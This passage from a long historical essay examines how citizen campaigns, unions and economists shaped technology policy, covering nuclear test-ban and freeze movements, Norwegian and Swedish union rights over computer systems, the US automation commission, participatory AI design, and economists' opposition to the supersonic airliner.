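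Louise Reiss, a doctor, organised the tooth collection. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, women volunteers held "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year. The project was independent of the AEC, but it received several large government grants through the Public Health Service. The laboratory at Washington University opened in 1961. Its radiation counter was shielded with steel from a First World War battleship, because steel that old contains no fallout.

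The researchers also had to work out when a tooth had absorbed its strontium, because part of each baby tooth forms before birth. Rosenthal, a biochemist on the project, treated the level in a tooth as a weighted average of the levels before and after birth. About 32 per cent of the crown of a baby incisor forms before birth, but only 5 per cent of the crown of a second molar does. If the level was 1 unit during pregnancy and 4 units in infancy, the incisor would show about 3.0 units (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 4) and the molar about 3.9. Comparing different types of teeth without this correction would have given false trends.

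The first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in baby teeth had almost tripled since testing began, according to the encyclopedia article *Baby Tooth Survey*. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as those born in 1950. That finding cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until the end of the decade.

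According to the same encyclopedia article, Kennedy signed the treaty after seeing the survey's results. There is better evidence that the survey reached the Senate, where Eric Reiss, a doctor at Washington University, presented it in support of the treaty. Negotiators had already agreed on the treaty by then, so his testimony could help only with ratification.

The survey measured exposure and could not show that anyone had fallen ill. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The campaigners were closer to the truth than the AEC, mainly because some scientists outside the weapons programme were willing to take the measurements.

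### The petition, SANE and Women Strike for Peace

In May 1957 Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. The biologist Barry Commoner, who helped found the St. Louis committee, worked on it with him. More than 9,000 scientists worldwide had signed by January 1958, when Pauling took the petition to the United Nations. A Senate subcommittee later demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures, but Pauling refused to give them. The reference publisher EBSCO considers it no coincidence that the Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the test ban took effect.

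The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, brought in non-scientists. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped found it in 1957 and wrote its first newspaper advertisement, which called on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. SANE saw a halt to testing as a place to start on the larger problem of arms control.

Some women in SANE found its male leaders too slow. On 1 November 1961, after the Soviet Union and the United States had both resumed testing, women in 60 American cities held a one-day strike under the slogan "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race". Organisers put the turnout at 50,000, but Robinson (2021), who worked with the group, notes in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* that the movement's own historian could not verify the number.

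The women presented themselves as ordinary housewives, wore hats and white gloves, and brought their children. They lobbied Congress, sent 50 delegates to disarmament talks in Geneva, and urged families to threaten to cancel their milk deliveries unless the milk was decontaminated. They kept no membership list, because anti-communist investigators had damaged older peace groups. When a congressional committee summoned 14 of them in December 1962, supporters handed the witnesses roses and the press mocked the congressmen.

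Hundreds of the women picketed the White House in heavy rain on 15 January 1962. Kennedy told reporters that day that he had seen them and considered their message received, but he resumed atmospheric testing that spring.

### From a halt in testing to a treaty

The three nuclear powers had stopped testing once already, in late 1958. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, considers public concern a key factor in that halt. The United States also stopped because the Soviet Union had put it under pressure by announcing its own halt in March 1958, and because a panel of White House scientists had advised that a ban would leave the country ahead in most classes of weapon.

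The governments then spent years arguing about verification. In 1958 experts from both sides agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, but small explosions could look like earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected inspectors would be spies. New American data then suggested the problem was worse than the experts had thought. Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

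By early 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections apart. The Soviet Union had offered two or three a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev believed the Americans had already agreed to his number and felt cheated. Cousins had first gone to Moscow in December 1962, after Pope John XXIII asked him to help improve relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin, and by now he was carrying messages for Kennedy as well. In April he spent six hours with Khrushchev, who finally accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding but said the next move was Kennedy's.

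Cousins urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviet people a new relationship, and Kennedy's speechwriter used Cousins's draft. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators in Moscow then dropped underground tests from the ban, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the treaty in 12 days, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

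The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. It did not reduce any arsenal or stop anyone from building new weapons. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

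The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. They add that it made underground testing routine, which helped the arms race continue. The treaty also took away the campaigners' best issue, fallout. Wittner concedes, in an article republished by OpEdNews (2023), that popular pressure against testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry.

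### Why did Kennedy and Khrushchev agree?

Robinson reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, rather than the arms controllers inside the government, with persuading Kennedy to support the treaty. A magazine printed this in 1970, seven years after the treaty, but it is still strong evidence because Wiesner was there and had no obvious reason to play down his own colleagues' work.

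Records from the time show that earlier leaders also felt the pressure. At a National Security Council meeting in May 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower complained that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" and suggested that accepting a halt in testing might help. In 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth moral isolation and feared losing allies such as Japan and Britain. Both men worried about opinion abroad at least as much as about American voters.

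Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, puts particular weight on Cousins. He quotes Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, who wrote that the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech on its own. He cites a letter from Cousins in the speechwriter's papers, dated 30 April 1963, which asks for such a speech. Wittner relies largely on Cousins's own memoir for what Cousins and the two leaders said in private. He admits that Cousins was unusually well connected, but thinks that leading a movement added to his influence.

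Historians who doubt that the campaign was decisive can point to the same government files, where much of the discussion is about which countries would get the bomb next. Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, and his advisers wanted a treaty largely to put pressure on China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments into looking for an agreement. Khrushchev, who was under no pressure from American mothers, rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963.

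The limited ban was not the campaigners' idea either. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the AEC, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until someone solved the verification problem. Dulles told him it was politically impossible, because the United States would take the blame if the talks collapsed. Eisenhower offered Moscow something similar that April, without success. The 1963 treaty was therefore closer to McCone's proposal than to SANE's.

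The campaign probably explains why governments treated atmospheric testing as a problem they had to solve. A government that cared only about the spread of nuclear weapons would have had little reason to settle for a ban that left underground tests legal. Kennedy listed the fear of fallout among his reasons for the treaty in his July address, alongside lower tension and national security. The missile crisis and the worry about China better explain why agreement came in 1963, and the quarrel over inspections explains why it didn't cover underground tests. Without the campaign, governments might still have reached some agreement after the crisis, but it is harder to see why they would have dealt with fallout first.

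### The Nuclear Freeze

The next mass campaign, known as the Freeze, had a broader aim. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Each side could check that the other had stopped. The idea was easy to explain, and local groups put it to a vote. In the spring of 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it, and in June one of the largest demonstrations in American history took place in Central Park in New York. In November voters approved the Freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it.

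President Ronald Reagan opposed the Freeze. His administration argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate cuts. Reagan also suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the campaign. In his March 1983 speech calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he asked evangelical ministers to speak out against the Freeze.

The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after members had added amendments that weakened it. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a new long-range missile that Freeze supporters opposed. Many congressmen had found they could vote for both, which is close to co-optation. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 states.

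### "The Challenge of Peace"

The American Catholic bishops worked on the same questions more slowly. In November 1980 they decided to write a pastoral letter, a formal statement of teaching, on war and peace. The five bishops on the drafting committee disagreed from the start. They included Thomas Gumbleton, a leader of the Catholic peace movement, and John O'Connor, who had been a navy chaplain. Joseph Bernardin, later the archbishop of Chicago, chaired the committee.

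The committee held hearings for about a year. Its witnesses included theologians, peace activists, military men, Reagan's defence secretary Caspar Weinberger and two of Weinberger's predecessors. The bishops then published their drafts and invited comment, which was unusual for church teaching. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to complain that a draft ignored American proposals for arms reductions. European bishops raised a different objection at a meeting in Rome in January 1983. NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks invaded, and the European bishops feared that condemning this threat would leave Western Europe exposed.

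The second draft of the letter had asked governments to "halt" new weapons. The third changed the word to "curb", and officials welcomed this as an improvement. Bernardin publicly denied that the bishops now agreed with the administration's policy. The full conference met in Chicago in May, restored "halt", and approved the letter by 238 votes to 9.

*The Challenge of Peace* starts from the Catholic just-war tradition, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and any attack whose harm is out of proportion to its purpose. The bishops concluded that nobody may ever use nuclear weapons against cities, even in retaliation. They could see no situation that would justify using them first, because they doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war small. Clark and Weinberger assured them that the United States did not target civilians "as such". The bishops replied that planners had identified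 60 military targets in Moscow alone, so an attack on military targets could still kill enormous numbers of people.

This led to the hardest question in the letter, which was whether a country could threaten to use nuclear weapons if almost any use of them would be wrong. The threat seemed wrong too, but it might be what prevented a war. Pope John Paul II had said in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The bishops followed him and gave deterrence "strictly conditioned" acceptance. Pacifists thought this excused the arsenals. Conservative Catholics such as the writer Michael Novak thought nuclear weapons would not deter anyone if using them was forbidden. The bishops never fully resolved the problem, but they said which parts of the letter were binding moral principles and which were practical judgements that Catholics could reject.

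The letter did not change American nuclear policy. The government kept its nuclear weapons, its targeting plans and the option of using nuclear weapons first. But the bishops' hearings obliged senior officials to defend nuclear strategy in moral terms, in writing, to people who had studied it. The letter also made it harder to dismiss critics of the arms race as dupes of Moscow, since these bishops were mostly anti-communist. That probably helped the Freeze in Congress, though nobody can separate the bishops' effect from that of the existing campaign.

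### Protest, strength or Gorbachev?

Reagan's policy did change. In 1981 his administration postponed talks on long-range weapons so that it could build up its own forces first. In May 1982, as the Freeze spread, he proposed deep cuts in these weapons, and negotiations opened in June. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all of both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

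Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped bring presidents to the negotiating table, in this case and in earlier ones. He describes three ways this can happen: activists can make a policy likely to lose votes, change the balance among political elites (especially in Congress), and supply ideas that officials use in their own bureaucratic battles. He uses statistics and case histories, paying close attention to the order of events. He mainly explains why talks began rather than why they led to treaties.

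Wittner makes the larger claim, using memoirs, government files and interviews. Robert McFarlane, who followed Clark as national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the Freeze as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election. In his memoirs, George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalls Reagan saying in October 1983 that if arms control remained a hot issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty grew out of an offer Reagan made in 1981, when huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against new American missiles. Some officials who favoured the offer expected Moscow to refuse it.

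Reagan's defenders use the missiles to argue the opposite. Protesters failed to keep them out of Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first ones arrived in late 1983, but they returned in 1985, and the Soviet Union eventually gave up a larger number of its own missiles to have the American ones removed. If the protesters had won, the defenders argue, the United States would have had less to trade. Paul Lettow, who worked from declassified National Security Council papers, adds that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades, so he hardly needed the Freeze to turn him against them.

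Other historians think the decisive change took place in Moscow. Two years of mass protest in the West produced no treaty under Gorbachev's predecessors. Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts and the on-site inspections that Khrushchev had refused, and Soviet records show him telling colleagues that the country could not afford the arms race. Wittner answers that Gorbachev had listened to Western scientists and doctors who opposed the bomb, and had written that his "new thinking" drew on antiwar movements. But Gorbachev made that remark in a book for foreign readers, whom he wanted to impress, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

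The evidence is strongest for Gorbachev's importance, because no agreement was possible without him. Knopf's claim is also well supported, since the administration moved towards talks while the Freeze was growing and its officials admitted they were worried. It is much less clear that American protest affected the terms of the 1987 treaty. The halt to all new weapons that the Freeze demanded never happened.

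### A ban without the countries that have the bomb

After the Cold War, campaigners sought a treaty that did not depend on persuading a nuclear power. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of citizens' groups, worked with survivors, the Red Cross and sympathetic governments to get countries without nuclear weapons to agree to one. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021 (Kawasaki, 2026). It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. The Holy See ratified it on the first day it could, and two months later Pope Francis condemned the "very possession" of the weapons, going further than the bishops had in 1983.

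At the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 full members, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to a UN report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American weapons for protection, have not joined either, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that countries have joined more slowly than they joined the main earlier treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

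Campaigners had much more influence over this text than SANE had over the 1963 treaty, partly because the governments that would have objected did not take part in the negotiations. For the same reason, the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters say that it fills a gap in international law and makes the weapons harder to justify. Its members can also act without those governments in some areas. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

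The nuclear powers have moved in the other direction. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. The nine nuclear-armed states spent a record $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before, by ICAN's own count. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports disarmament, told the conference in *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) that the ban had strengthened norms against nuclear weapons but had not put enough pressure on the countries that have them. It asked members to press Washington, Moscow and Beijing directly to freeze the size of their nuclear forces.

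## Computers at work: Scandinavian unions in the 1970s and the American automation debate

Trade unions had more direct power over computers at work than campaigners had over nuclear weapons. The campaigners had to persuade governments, while employers needed union members to run the machines and a strike could stop production. In the 1960s, unions in Scandinavia and the United States worried about what computers would do to jobs. Scandinavian unions won legal rights to take part in decisions about the computer systems their members used. American union leaders got three seats on a national commission, but Congress did little with the commission's proposals.

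### Nygaard and the metalworkers

Kristen Nygaard worked at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo. He and Ole-Johan Dahl designed Simula, a programming language for simulating processes such as factory production, and organisations in Norway and Sweden began using it in 1965. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalls realising that these simulations would change the content and pace of people's jobs, mostly for the worse.

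He had spent years in operational research, which uses mathematics to find the best use of people and equipment. He knew that the "best" use depends on whose aims the analyst starts from, so he wanted analysts to work out one solution for management's aims and another for the employees', and to show both solutions to each side. Nobody who paid for such studies took the idea seriously. In 1967 he decided to help the unions build their own expertise.

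Local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union were asking about numerically controlled machines, which are guided by coded instructions instead of a worker's hand. In 1970 the union's congress resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor", and the union applied to the national research council for money to study computers from the workers' point of view.

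*The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) reports that the committee handling the application met in the offices of the industry's employers' association. The association tried to move the project to a technical institute it trusted more, but the union's leader, Leif Skau, refused, and work began at the Computing Center in January 1971. The employers still gave the researchers full information about the planning and computer systems at four factories.

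Under the first plan, Nygaard and a colleague would study those systems, interview union members about what they wanted, and write guidelines. The union's national board liked the plan. Over the summer Nygaard grew uneasy, because it would produce reports and inform two researchers but leave the members no better able to deal with their employers. The interviews would not help much either, since people who had never studied such systems could hardly say what they wanted from them.

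That autumn he told the steering committee that the plan had to change completely. The committee voted unanimously that from then on, only actions the union took, locally or nationally, would count as results of the project. A report would be useful only if it led to such an action.

The researchers first wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing for trade unionists. From the summer of 1972, about 30 members at each factory met in groups of six to eight. They chose their own questions, got help from the researchers and company staff, wrote much of the reports themselves and took important decisions to ordinary union meetings:

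- At Hydraulikk, in Brattvåg, they wrote an action programme on company policy.
- At the Kongsberg weapons factory they evaluated a new control system.
- At NEBB, an electrical manufacturer in Oslo, they examined the organisation, control systems and working conditions.
- At the Øglænd bicycle factory in Sandnes they assessed plans for a new production building.

Nygaard reports that one of the local unions got a production control system changed in several important ways. About 120 people took part in the project, which ended in spring 1973, and only two of them were researchers.

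### From a tyre factory to national law

In 1974 the car tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control production, and the local union asked Nygaard to help it negotiate. The company and the union signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. It gave employees a right to information about the company's data systems and a part in designing, introducing and using them.

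Less than a year later, the national confederations of unions and employers signed a similar framework agreement, and the government made a similar one with public-sector unions. Under the national agreement, workers could negotiate over privacy and elect "data shop stewards", colleagues who represented them on computer questions. Nygaard later counted about 2,000 of these stewards.

The Working Environment Act of 1977 extended the principle to every enterprise in Norway. Employers had to keep workers and their representatives continuously informed about systems for planning and carrying out work, including planned changes. They also had to train workers to understand the systems and let them take part in designing them. These requirements covered all planning and control systems, computerized or not, but did not give workers a veto.

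Elgsaas and Hegna describe the 1975 agreement and the clause in the Act as direct results of the metalworkers' project. Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, so he had some reason to view it favorably. But the order of events fits their account, and the two historians can name people who brought the idea to parliament. The Labour Party, which had close ties to the unions, was in government. Torbjørn Berntsen, who led parliament's work on the bill, had been a local metalworkers' leader and knew several people involved in the project.

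Sweden gives some idea of what might have happened without Nygaard. Martin, in *Unions, the Quality of Work, and Technological Change in Sweden*, explains that the main employers' confederation had long insisted on a clause in every collective agreement that let management alone decide how work was organised. In the winter of 1969–70, a wave of strikes without union approval showed union leaders that they were losing authority over their members. They could not negotiate the clause away, so they turned to parliament, which passed a co-determination law in 1976 requiring employers to negotiate over changes in production.

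Swedish unions had won this right through a general campaign over working life. Norwegian unions had similar political allies and would probably have won some say over technology even without the project. The project more plausibly explains why Norway had agreements and elected stewards specifically for computer systems so early.

### How much did workers use these rights?

In Sweden the law was slow to take effect. The Social Democrats lost power in 1976, the year the law passed, and employers then felt able to resist a central agreement on how to apply it. Unions and employers reached one only in 1982.

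Elgsaas and Hegna write that computers entered Norwegian workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, largely because of union involvement and the Act. Nygaard thought Norway had few systems, if any, that spied on their users. These are participants' judgements, and the lack of conflict could also mean that stewards seldom objected.

Lloyd and Payne (2025) provide more independent evidence in *Digitalisation, unions and ‘country-effect’*. They interviewed union officers and shop stewards in the Norwegian and British food and drink industry, and compared workplaces with strong and weak unions. British unions have no legal right to be consulted about technology unless it leads to redundancies. A strong local union made more difference in Norway than in Britain, which suggests that legal rights help most where active stewards use them. Only about half of Norwegian workers in the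 industry belong to a union.

Lloyd and Payne also cite cases in which well-organised unions, including Norwegian ones, restricted digital surveillance. When talks over a monitoring system broke down at one Norwegian telecommunications company, the union went to the data protection authority, which ruled the system unlawful. Management then resumed negotiations. Such cases show that the rights can work, but researchers know much less about how often workers use them.

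### The American automation commission

American unions, politicians and journalists mostly asked how many jobs automation would leave. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee describes an "automation panic" in the mid-1960s, when people feared that computer-directed machines would put millions out of work. In August 1964, at President Lyndon Johnson's request, Congress created a commission to study the problem.

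Three of its 14 members came from unions: Walter Reuther, president of the car workers, Joseph Beirne, president of the communications workers, and Albert Hayes, a former president of the machinists. The others included the economist Robert Solow, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the heads of Polaroid and IBM. Thomas Watson of IBM joined the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because his company sold them.

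In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. The commission argued that technology did put particular people out of work in particular places, but that the general level of unemployment depended on how fast output grew. To stop unemployment rising, output had to grow at least as fast as the labour force and hourly productivity combined, less any fall in average working hours.

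By the commission's figures, productivity was rising by 2.8 per cent a year, the labour force was about to grow by 1.9 per cent a year, and average hours were falling by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. The economy therefore had to grow by about 4.3 or 4.4 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, and unemployment rose. From then until the end of 1965 it grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", provided that governments kept demand growing.

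The commission still made bold proposals. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, giving useful public jobs to people who could not find other work. It also called for a minimum income for every family, access to 14 years of free public education for everyone, a national computer system to match people with jobs, and permanent help for families who had to leave declining areas.

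It said much less about who should control new machines. It left adjustment at work mainly to employers, employees and unions to settle privately, with the government supplying research and assistance. Johnson had specifically asked about working hours, but the members could not agree on a meaningful recommendation.

The report had to satisfy members who disagreed with each other. The union members signed it but complained that it lacked urgency. They also wanted national economic planning, with unions and other interest groups taking part. Philip Sporn, from the electricity industry, thought the report gave too little weight to the benefits of technology, and he opposed even a permanent body to discuss national goals.

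### What Congress did with the proposals

Unemployment was 5.0 per cent when Congress created the commission and 3.8 per cent when it reported, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). The fear that had led to the commission was fading. Prout (2023), in *Guaranteed Income? 14th Grade?*, excerpted on the history site Bunk, writes that the proposals were shelved because of economic shifts and political caution.

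The income floor stayed under discussion longer than most of the other proposals. A February 1966 newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand said it could affect as many as 35 million Americans and that Johnson's economic report had called the idea worth further study. In 1968 Johnson appointed another commission, this time on income. *Heineman Commission Proposal* attributes this partly to his administration's wish to postpone action until after that year's election.

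In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a guaranteed income of $500 a year for each adult in a family and $300 for each child, or $1,600 for a couple with two children. Zelleke's *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon’s Family Assistance Plan* partly credits Johnson's second commission for the proposal, although the commission's report came out three months after Nixon's speech. Congress never enacted the plan. According to *The Failure of Welfare Reform*, the plan's sponsors withdrew their support before the debate ended.

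By then the argument was about poverty and welfare and had little to do with automation. Congress funded public service jobs in 1971, but in response to higher unemployment after a recession. The union leaders had helped put radical ideas into an official report, which is a form of agenda-setting, but there is little sign that the report changed a law.

### Why the results differed

Scandinavian unions represented a far larger share of the workforce than American unions did. About 85 per cent of Swedish workers belonged to a union in 1983. Nygaard put the Norwegian figure at 80 per cent, but *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* gives 53 to 57 per cent over four decades. Even the lower figure is well above that of the United States, where roughly three in ten workers belonged to unions in the mid-1960s. Their large membership gave Scandinavian unions votes as well as bargaining power.

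Bargaining law also mattered. In December 1964, the month Johnson appointed the commission, the US Supreme Court decided a case about contracting out work. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that employers had no duty to bargain over decisions such as investing in labour-saving machinery. American unions could still win a say through individual contracts, as some have recently done with AI. Swedish employers had much the same freedom until 1976, when the unions' allies in parliament took it away, so the legal difference between the two countries was partly a result of the unions' different political power.

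In both Norway and Sweden, a party with close ties to the unions was in government when the laws passed. The United States had a sympathetic president and Democratic majorities in Congress, but American unions had no party of their own, and the Democrats also depended on conservative southern members who opposed much of what unions wanted. Gustavsen and Hunnius (1981), in *Industrial Relations in Norway*, add that the state, employers and unions in Norway were used to working closely together. This habit of cooperation may help explain why employers who had tried to take over the metalworkers' project still opened their factories to it.

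Sirianni, in *Worker Participation in the Late Twentieth Century*, points to the labour market to explain the difference between Sweden and the United States. Swedish companies were short of workers and depended on exports, so managers had reasons of their own to make jobs more attractive. American managers could replace people who left. This explanation fits the 1970s better than the late 1960s, when American unemployment was also low. It also explains managers' experiments with teamwork better than it explains laws that employers had resisted.

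The forecasts had a large effect on the American debate. The commission was right that demand could keep people employed during the 1960s, but by calming the fear of mass unemployment, it removed much of the pressure to adopt its proposals. The Norwegian metalworkers had asked who would decide how a computer system organised their work, a question that remained even when everyone had a job. Large union memberships and friendly governments probably did most to win the Scandinavian laws, but the unions had also chosen a demand that stayed relevant when the economy was strong.

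### Software from somewhere else

Researchers built on the Norwegian project and others like it to develop *participatory design*, in which designers learn how workers do their jobs and workers learn what the technology could do. The method suits a factory setting up its own system, but it is harder to use when an employer buys a finished product from abroad.

By the 1980s, Martin explains, Swedish unions had found that a right to negotiate over new equipment meant little if every available product limited the quality of work in the same way. The unions therefore tried to influence research and development. In a project called UTOPIA, researchers worked with graphic workers on computer tools for producing newspapers. Martin considers the project promising but identifies two obstacles. Companies controlled most of the technical expertise, and workers in different occupations, often in different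 unions, disagreed about who should do the new jobs.

The problem is greater with AI. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) want to apply the Scandinavian tradition to it, but they concede that no community can realistically take part in training general-purpose models that cost more than a billion dollars. They also review critics who find a "participatory ceiling" on communities' control over such models. Other researchers have found that most projects consult people only after developers have made the main technical decisions, and seldom give them any control.

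Elmqvist and colleagues reply that people can still shape the systems that developers build on top of these models for a particular school, farm or factory. They can help choose the data, decide how the system should behave, and judge whether it suits their work. Participation can also reach beyond one workplace. In one project, contributors without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages. Some researchers argue that larger-scale participation would need lasting investment, as commercial AI did.

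This is a reasonable answer for many tools at work, but it leaves the most important decisions about frontier AI to the companies that train the models. A Norwegian shop steward can use the law to question how an employer uses an AI system to schedule or monitor staff, even if the software comes from California. But the employer may not know how the model works, and the steward has no right to negotiate with the company that made it. FEPS's *Algorithmic governance in Norway* (2024), from a European think tank close to social democratic parties, recommends stronger co-determination over software that manages workers and a clear position on what outside suppliers are responsible for.

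## Economists and technology policy: the supersonic airliner, acid rain and carbon taxes

Economists have a reputation for expertise and, in the United States, jobs inside the government, but they cannot stop production as a union can, and they speak for no large bloc of voters. In an article for Oxford University Press (2015), the sociologists Elizabeth Popp Berman and Daniel Hirschman point out that economics is the only social science with its own White House office, the Council of Economic Advisers, and the only one that controls a major area of policy, through the Federal Reserve. Yet politicians often ignore economists' advice.

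Hirschman and Berman (2014) argue in *Do economists make policies?* that much of economists' influence is indirect, coming from the profession's general authority, the posts economists hold, and the methods officials use to compare policies. If that is right, a public letter from famous economists should achieve little by itself. The fight over an American supersonic airliner is hard for this theory to explain, because economists inside the government lost, while those outside it were on the winning side.

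### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the government would help develop a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flew faster than sound. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and Kennedy feared losing the market to them. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) reports that taxpayers were to cover 75 per cent of the development costs, and that the Johnson administration raised this share to 90 per cent.

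An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion. This sonic boom follows the plane along its supersonic route, over a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Afterwards 73 per cent of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed for damage such as broken glass. Those booms averaged 1.3 pounds of extra pressure per square foot, whereas Boeing's later design would have produced about 2 pounds in level flight and 3.5 while accelerating.

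The sonic boom also made the demand forecasts doubtful. Officials said the government would recover its money if Boeing sold 300 aircraft, and would earn a $1 billion return if it sold 500. But *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written a few years after the programme ended, says many of the FAA's market estimates assumed that airlines could fly at supersonic speed over land. If the public refused to accept the noise, the plane's speed would be useful only over oceans. Kennedy's proposal had relied on market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded there was "no economic justification" for the programme.

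William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory for Harvard and MIT, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the biologist John Edsall. He ran it from home in the evenings and on weekends, and built a machine to address newsletters to its roughly 4,000 members. He sent press releases to about 200 newspapers, along with maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear regular booms. His handbook on the subject sold more than 100,000 copies, and he mailed thousands more to congressmen and airline officials.

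Some of the government's own advisers agreed with him. President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. Hendrik Houthakker of the Council of Economic Advisers sat on one review, whose economics panel seriously doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets. The physicist Richard Garwin led the other, which recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead with the plane anyway, and his administration tried to keep both reports confidential. That December the Senate voted 58 to 22 against cutting off the money.

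### What the economists told Congress

In 1970 the newly formed Coalition Against the SST and two aides to Senator J. William Fulbright approached 16 prominent economists. Fifteen of them, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements opposing the project on economic grounds. Fulbright put the statements into the Senate's record on 15 September. The sixteenth, Henry Wallich, an adviser to the Treasury, thought the United States should proceed if Concorde turned out to be viable.

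Economists challenged the government's figures in more detail before the final votes in March 1971. Supporters of the SST advertised 150,000 jobs, but Wassily Leontief of Harvard expected fewer than 3,000 in the near future. The Treasury secretary promised a gain of up to $22 billion in foreign trade over 20 years, but critics pointed out that the government's trade estimates ignored the money American passengers would spend abroad. Friedman called the government's arguments "demonstrable fallacies". Paul Samuelson, who had just won the Nobel Prize, told a Senate committee that the $800 million already spent was no reason to continue. By that logic, he said, the case for continuing would be even stronger once the government had wasted $1.8 billion.

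The Transportation Department had sent congressmen a map of the SST subcontracts each state could expect. George Eads, a young economist at Princeton, drew another map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would receive. The department's under secretary had told Congress that conventional cost-benefit analysis did not suit the SST (Statement of James M. Beggs, 1970).

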